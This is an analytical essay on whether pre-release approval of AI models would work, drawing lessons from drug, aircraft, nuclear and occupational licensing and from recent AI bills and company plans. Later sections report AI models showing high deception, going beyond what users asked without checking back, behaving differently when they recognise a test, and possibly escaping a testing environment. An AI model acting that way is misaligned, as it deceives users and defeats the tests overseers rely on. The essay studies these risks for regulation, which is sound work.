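Approval also misses harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in the trials that precede it. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after one of its own trials confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of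 the lawsuits over the drug.

Liability therefore compensated people whom approval had failed to protect, but how much it improved safety is unclear. The settlement came three years after the withdrawal. Fear of lawsuits may have made Merck act sooner, or made it slower to look for the problem.

### Should approval protect a company from lawsuits?

US courts have ruled differently for different products on whether federal approval protects a manufacturer from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocks many suits against its manufacturer. A year later it allowed a suit over a drug whose label the FDA had approved.

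*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) is a model of when litigation or regulation makes sense. In the model, companies capture only part of their products' benefit to society, and both courts and regulators sometimes mistake a safe product for an unsafe one or the reverse. A company with a safe product may stay out of the market for fear that a court will wrongly blame it. A regulator can remove that fear by approving the product in advance and protecting the company from some or all damages.

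Suppose an AI model would bring the public $50 million of benefits and its developer $3 million of profit, but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. After an accident, a court would wrongly find the developer negligent 40% of the time. The developer would therefore expect to pay $4 million in damages, more than its profit, so it would not release the model. The public would lose $40 million, which is the $50 million of benefits minus $10 million of expected harm. If approval shielded the developer from liability, it would release the model.

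Shielding approved companies from liability is dangerous when the regulator makes mistakes. Suppose it approves a model that has a 10% chance of causing the same accident. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the benefit, but a shielded developer has no financial reason to hold the model back. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that full protection suits products whose benefits exceed the harm even when a company skips precautions, and that otherwise an approved company should still face reduced damages. They suggest that full protection might suit vaccines but not aircraft. An AI model that could cause a catastrophe looks more like an aircraft. However, their analysis leaves out companies that cannot pay the damages they owe.

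### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Every new airliner design needs a certificate from an aviation authority. Between February 2009 and January 2025, US passenger airlines had no accident that killed more than one passenger. Certification contributed to this record, as did pilot training, confidential reports of near misses, and independent investigators who publish their findings after each crash. There is no comparison group of uncertified airliners, so we cannot measure how much certification contributed.

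The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had not explained the software fully to the FAA or to pilots. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people. The FAA then calculated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

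Authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Boeing put the direct cost at roughly $20 billion, about 80 times the $243.6 million criminal fine it agreed to pay in 2021. But the FAA was slow to act, grounding the aircraft only after the second crash and after several other countries had done so.

American nuclear regulation is stricter still, with inspectors based permanently at each plant. No radiation from an accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed anyone outside the plant. That is a good record, but there have been few reactors, and serious accidents would be rare under many systems of regulation.

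The delay and expense of approval are easier to see. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, applied for approval of its design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. The company says preparing the application cost more than $500 million. American regulators authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high building costs and weak demand for electricity also explain the gap.

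Licensed reactors have also had accidents. A reactor at the licensed Three Mile Island plant partly melted down in 1979, and operators set up their joint safety body in response. Japan's Fukushima plant was licensed too, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2012 called the disaster there "man-made" and blamed collusion between the operator, the government and the regulators.

### Licences for workers

More than a quarter of American workers need a licence to do their jobs. A 2015 White House report reviewed studies of many occupations and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality or safety in only two of 12 studies, but with higher prices in nine of 11. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues later studied an online market for home services such as plumbing. States with stricter licensing had less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied.

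Licensing can still help when the work is dangerous and customers cannot judge it. D. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown and colleagues studied American midwives in the early twentieth century, when only some states required licences. Licensing reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%.

This research is a useful warning, but an AI licence would work differently from an occupational one. Applicants for an occupational licence take a test once, often on general knowledge, and boards made up of people in the same profession usually run the licensing. An AI authority would test a particular model and could test it again after each change. The finding about prices probably applies to AI more readily than the finding about quality, since any licence limits who can compete.

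The table separates what approval seems to have contributed in each field from what other measures had to supply.

| Field | What approval appears to have prevented | What approval missed | What dealt with the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | General sale of thalidomide in the US | Heart risks of Vioxx | The maker's later trial, then lawsuits |
| Airliners | Some unsafe designs, but nobody can count them | The 737 MAX software | Grounding, after two crashes |
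| Reactors | Hard to separate from inspection | The risks at Three Mile Island and Fukushima | Peer inspection in the US, closures in Japan |
| Occupations | Some deaths in childbirth, but little in most other studies | Poor work by licensed people | Customer complaints and reviews |

Approval worked best where the authority could demand an experiment that revealed the danger. It did worse when the applicant controlled the evidence, as Boeing did. Inspection addresses faults that develop after approval. The randomized studies of workplaces give better evidence for inspection than there is for licensing.

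### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review each decision after it is made, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. If the early results are bad, few patients will have been exposed.

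The size of each stage determines which faults it can reveal. The table shows the chance of at least one serious mistake in each stage, assuming one prescription per patient.

| How often the system makes a serious mistake | Within the first 100 patients | Within the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A stage of 500 patients would almost certainly reveal a common fault, if the physicians recognise it, but would probably miss a rare one. Missing a rare fault may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for an AI model whose worst failure could kill thousands of people, because the authority could not wait for the first failure before acting.

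The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is legally closer to a temporary exemption than to a licence. It relaxes certain state rules for the company for 12 months from launch and states that this is not an endorsement. A patient whom the system physically harms can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. Utah has thus kept liability as a backstop to its approval, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer would advise when a regulator might misjudge a product's dangers. The clause that preserves this right covers only physical harm, so it would not help someone who suffered only a financial loss.

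### China's filing rules

China has the broadest system of checks before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can tell a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

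A technical standard issued in 2024 describes the tests. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 at random and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and it must refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The last requirement is a sensible guard against companies making models overcautious to avoid liability.

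Much of the testing concerns political content and other material that the government forbids, so it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. A pass mark of 90% makes sense only for faults that each do limited damage, because a model could pass while giving dangerous instructions in response to a few unusual questions. The rules do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they leave out most internal use.

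The Chinese system shows that a government can require approval for hundreds of services without stopping the industry. Its effect on their safety is harder to judge, since nobody appears to have compared harms from services before and after filing.

### Proposals to let the US government block a model

In September 2026, a group of US senators was discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. The bill would also place a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

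Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Unlike in a negligence suit, the company would have to produce the evidence, and do so before anyone was harmed.

A right to challenge a refusal in court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But a judge would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous before it had harmed anyone, after hearing opposing experts from the developer and the government. If the company could release the model while the case continued, the government's power to refuse would have little effect.

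*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators had published no text and disagreed over who should run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Cantwell then published her own principles, which include a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

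The largest developers' own proposals differ on whether the government could block a release. Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* is a close reading of the plan OpenAI published under the same title in June 2026. Khan explains that the plan would make testing by a federal centre compulsory before release, but the centre could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block a release or reverse one that had already happened.

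Under OpenAI's plan, a bad result would still warn customers and could support a later lawsuit, but it would not block the model's release. A deadline also gives a developer a reason to submit a model when the centre is busiest. The FDA's deadlines are less risky because a drug stays off the market until the agency decides.

### A release gate that a company controls

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. The model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help (*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, The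 News International, 2026), so both faults mattered more than they would in a simple chatbot.

The decision shows how well a pre-release check can work when the people running it know the product. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted on it before releasing the model. No court or outside regulator could have done so as quickly. The decision was presumably also expensive, since the company gave up weeks of sales to competitors.

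OpenAI was not required to make this decision, however. It chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result, and it could have reached a different conclusion under more commercial pressure. A rival with the same findings was free to release its model. California's SB 53 does little to change this, because it leaves each developer to write its own safety framework. The public learned of the decision only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, so companies may have released other models after closer internal debates that were never reported.

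It isn't clear how much liability contributed. OpenAI was facing more than 50 lawsuits by then, and releasing a model known to deceive people would have hurt its defense in later ones. Its staff may equally have been worried about the harm itself. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the refusal delayed its product line by weeks.

### Unreliable tests and models that recognise them

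Every approval system trades off two kinds of mistake, approving dangerous models and blocking safe ones. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and the test catches 60% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The authority would then block three dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and approve two dangerous ones.

About three-quarters of the blocked models would be safe. If blocking a safe model costs society $500 million, these wrong refusals cost about $4.75 billion in total. Stopping three dangerous models is worth that if they would have caused an average of more than about $1.6 billion of harm each. Even a mediocre test might therefore be worthwhile for models that could cause a catastrophe, but it would not be for a model that writes advertisements.

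The 60% is only a guess, and Khan points out that researchers have no accepted way to measure some risks, such as loss of control or the extent to which AI is speeding up its own development. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal centre would develop these methods later, with the companies it would be testing. Khan also warns against cancelling state laws before the federal tests exist, because there might be neither for some years.

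A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which can seriously undermine approval. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide. In the United States, the deception lasted roughly six years before researchers exposed it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

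An AI model may behave differently in tests and in real use without anyone programming it to. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models treated real targets as part of a simulation. A model that makes this mistake may behave worse in real use than its developer expects. Models may also behave better in a test when they recognize it as one. Approval alone is therefore not enough. An authority could also check models in real use after approval, as the emissions researchers did with vehicles, but it would need continuing access to the developer's records.

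### Private regulators and the risk of capture

An authority that depends on a company for information and future jobs may come to adopt the company's views. Economists call this capture, and the Boeing and Fukushima cases both have some of its features. It is a serious concern for AI because many of the experts have worked for the developers. Khan notes there are only about five leading developers, and thinks government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry, which does not yet exist.

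Others would rather have private regulators compete under government supervision. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, built a mathematical model of such a "regulatory market". In the model, AI companies race to build a valuable product, and a company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. Each company must use a licensed private regulator, which may or may not invest in good testing. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down. Companies can see how good their regulator is before deciding how careful to be, and over time both companies and regulators copy whoever is doing better.

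The results depend on how the government pays the regulators. If it pays them only for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator catches nobody and earns nothing, because companies behave safely when it is watching. Bova and colleagues prefer to pay every regulator and take the money back from one that misses an unsafe company it should have caught. In their main example, good testing costs a regulator 1 unit and the government pays 1.2. The table shows what each regulator earns when companies behave safely only under good regulators.

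| Payment rule | Regulator that invests in testing | Regulator that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Pay everyone, but take it back for a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the first rule, regulators stop investing and companies become unsafe again, while under the second, many regulators keep investing and companies are safer. The FRONTIER Act's assessors could lose their licences if they missed something, so their incentives would be closer to those under the second rule.

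In Bova and colleagues' model, companies' behavior best matched what was good for society when the detection rate was about 60%. At lower rates too many companies took dangerous risks, and at higher rates regulators slowed companies down even when the risks were worth taking. When they assumed that a disaster would also cause large harms that companies did not bear, slowing companies down mattered less and a higher rate was justified.

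A government regulator with the same detection rate reduced risk more than the private market did. It also intervened far more often when it should not have, because it kept testing at full strength even when the danger was low. Bova and colleagues see these results as a reason to prefer the market, but someone worried mainly about catastrophe could see them as a reason to prefer the government.

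These results come from a model whose main calculations use 50 companies and 50 regulators, whereas there are about five leading AI developers and no comparable private regulators. Nobody knows the real detection rate. The government must also be able to find unsafe companies that a private regulator missed, so it needs much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide. Bova and colleagues doubt that a government could bar a strong company from its own market entirely, and most of their results assume that regulators can only slow such a company down. If they are right, refusing a licence to one of the largest developers might not keep it out of the market.

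### Entry costs and harm before release

Approval costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. If testing a model cost $20 million, Anthropic would earn that in about three hours at its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would need almost five months. Khan describes the requirement as a tollbooth on the way into the most advanced tier of developers. OpenAI promises in its plan to spare smaller companies, but does not specify the threshold or who would pay.

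A high threshold would avoid most of this problem, since few start-ups train models on that scale. The government could also pay for the tests. Neither measure would prevent higher prices if approval kept the number of leading developers small, as occupational licences seem to do for plumbers. But if the potential harm is catastrophic, a market with fewer but more careful developers might still be better.

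Licensing a model's release does not prevent harm that occurs before release. The break-in at Hugging Face and the malicious code from Claude Mythos 5 both resulted from tests. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability does not cover harm from models that a developer uses only internally, for instance if one escapes its testing environment, although negligence law does. A strict rule on release could worsen the problem by encouraging developers to keep their most capable models for their own use.

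Drug regulation had the same gap. Before the FDA had decided on thalidomide, its American manufacturer gave samples to more than a thousand doctors in an informal trial, and those samples caused some of the American birth defects. The rules that followed required companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and let the agency stop a trial. An equivalent for AI would require developers to get permission, or at least give notice, before training a very capable model or giving it access to real systems. Officials would then have to judge a model that did not exist yet or was only a few days old, knowing much less about it than they would at release.
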